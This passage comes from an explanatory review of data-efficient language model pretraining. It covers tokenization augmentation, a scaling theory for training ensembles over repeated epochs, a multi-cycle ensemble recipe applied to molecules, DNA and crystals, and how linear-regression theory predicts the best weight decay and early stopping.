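On top of strong weight decay, this reduced the average loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. The gain grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.030 at 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. The estimate again depends on the formula used, and four formulas give values from 1.17 to 1.55 at 300 million tokens. The largest model also gained ten points on BoolQ, a test with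 yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence of better reading because the original model scored below chance.

Chai and Xiong tried another kind of augmentation, splitting the same text into tokens differently each time. It raised the loss in runs of up to four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs. Like other regularizers, it helps only when there is enough overfitting to prevent.

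### A theory of repeated training

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, derived how long an ensemble should train on a fixed dataset. Their models have fixed random features and as many trainable weights as training examples, which puts them at the interpolation threshold. Each model has its own features, but all train on the same examples.

Let "self" be the average squared error of one model, and "cross" the average product of the errors of two different models on the same input. An ensemble of E models then has the error

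cross + (self − cross)/E

If self is 1.0 and cross is 0.6, one model has an error of 1.0 and four together have an error of 0.7. Adding more models cannot reduce the error below 0.6, because that part comes from the shared data or from bias common to all the models.

Late in training, self grows like √τ, where τ is training time, while cross levels off. If the target gives equal weight to every feature, the part of the error that changes with time is approximately

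D/τ + H√τ/E

where D and H are positive constants. Longer training reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is lowest when τ^(3/2) = 2DE/H, so the best training time grows like E^(2/3). An ensemble of eight should train four times as long as the formula gives for one model. If the target depends mainly on the strong features, the best time grows in proportion to E. If it depends more on the weak ones, the best time stops growing.

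The theory also gives a way to split a computing budget between training more models and training each one longer. In the equal-weight case, a budget ten times as large should go toward about four times as many models, each trained about 2.5 times as long. In all three cases, the number of models grows at least as fast as the training time per model.

Yang and colleagues compared ensembles with larger single models, using transformers trained on 100 million tokens of web text. An ensemble of four models with 85 million parameters each had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width, which has about as many parameters as the four together. A loss in nats uses natural logarithms, so this difference means that the ensemble gave the correct token about 17 percent more probability, as a geometric average. For six model shapes, ensembles of four beat larger single models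 by 0.12 to 0.20 nats.

The benefit of averaging E models closely followed the predicted 1/E pattern. Larger ensembles did best with longer training, but the optimal number of epochs grew only as E^0.27, or by 45 percent from one model to four. The theory's exponents of 0, 2/3 and 1 apply to very large ensembles and models with fixed features, and Yang and colleagues describe the agreement as qualitative.

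None of these language models were trained with weight decay, which put the large single models at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning weight decay. Averaging four models with 300 million parameters each gave a loss of about 3.37, while their scaling law predicts about 3.47 for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters. Averaging therefore keeps its advantage under strong regularization.

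Studies disagree about how the best number of epochs changes with dataset size. Yang and colleagues found that it fell from 14 to 9 as the dataset grew from 10 to 100 million tokens, but Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that it rose with more text. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and picked the best point within each run, whereas the other two groups lowered the learning rate toward the end of separate runs. That difference or the lack of weight decay might explain the conflict, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

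### Molecules, DNA and crystals

The company Q Labs applied similar methods to scientific data in November 2026. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), its researchers report that in their own tests, one training recipe worked for molecules, DNA and crystal structures, all written as sequences of symbols.

The recipe gets an ensemble from a single training run. The learning rate repeatedly drops and jumps back up, and the researchers save a copy of the model at the end of each of 64 cycles. In each cycle, the model learns partly from the previous copy's predictions. The researchers then average the copies' predictions. The model also passes its data through the same layers two or three times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

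Satheesh and colleagues report matching an established model in each field with up to 56 times less unique data for molecules and 24 times less for DNA and crystals. Such multiples can correspond to small improvements in loss, because where extra data lower the loss only slowly, matching a small improvement takes a lot of data. In one run on molecules, the company's own tuned baseline for repeated data had a loss of 0.6095, the individual copies about 0.600, and the average of all 64 copies 0.5935.

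On eight tests of molecular properties, the fine-tuned models also beat a model trained on about 350 times as much data. This suggests that the benefits of regularization and averaging are not limited to English text, though independent groups have yet to report the same gains.

### Where the theory of small models holds

In linear regression, a larger model is never worse on average if the penalty is chosen well and the theorem's conditions hold. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in language models and cite the regression theory as an explanation.

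The theory even anticipates how the best penalty changes. Divided by the number of examples n, so that it applies to the average error, the best penalty for p features, noise s² and signal r² is

(p/n)(s²/r²)

which depends on the number of parameters and examples only through their ratio. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay rose with model size, fell with more text, and stayed near 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed. In Xu and colleagues' searches, the best value was 0.4 for 72 million parameters and 100 million tokens, for 140 million and 200 million, and for 257 million and 400 million. All three have about 0.7 parameters per token. The match is not exact at every size, and weight decay in these optimizers is not quite the same as a penalty on the loss, so the regression formula is a guide to the trend and not a way to calculate the setting.

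Early stopping also works as the linear theory suggests. Yang and colleagues found that, without weight decay, larger models generally reached a lower loss if training stopped at each model's best point. The smallest models (11 million parameters) reached that point after 21 epochs, and the largest (680 million) after about 6.

Wider image networks predict better even without explicit regularization, but this finding does not carry over so easily to language models, which get worse when they keep training on scarce text with little or no weight decay. Part of the difference comes from the measure used, since loss can rise while accuracy still improves, as happened in the 4,000-epoch training run on CIFAR-10. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, multiple-choice scores started to fall only after about twice as many epochs as the loss took to start rising.
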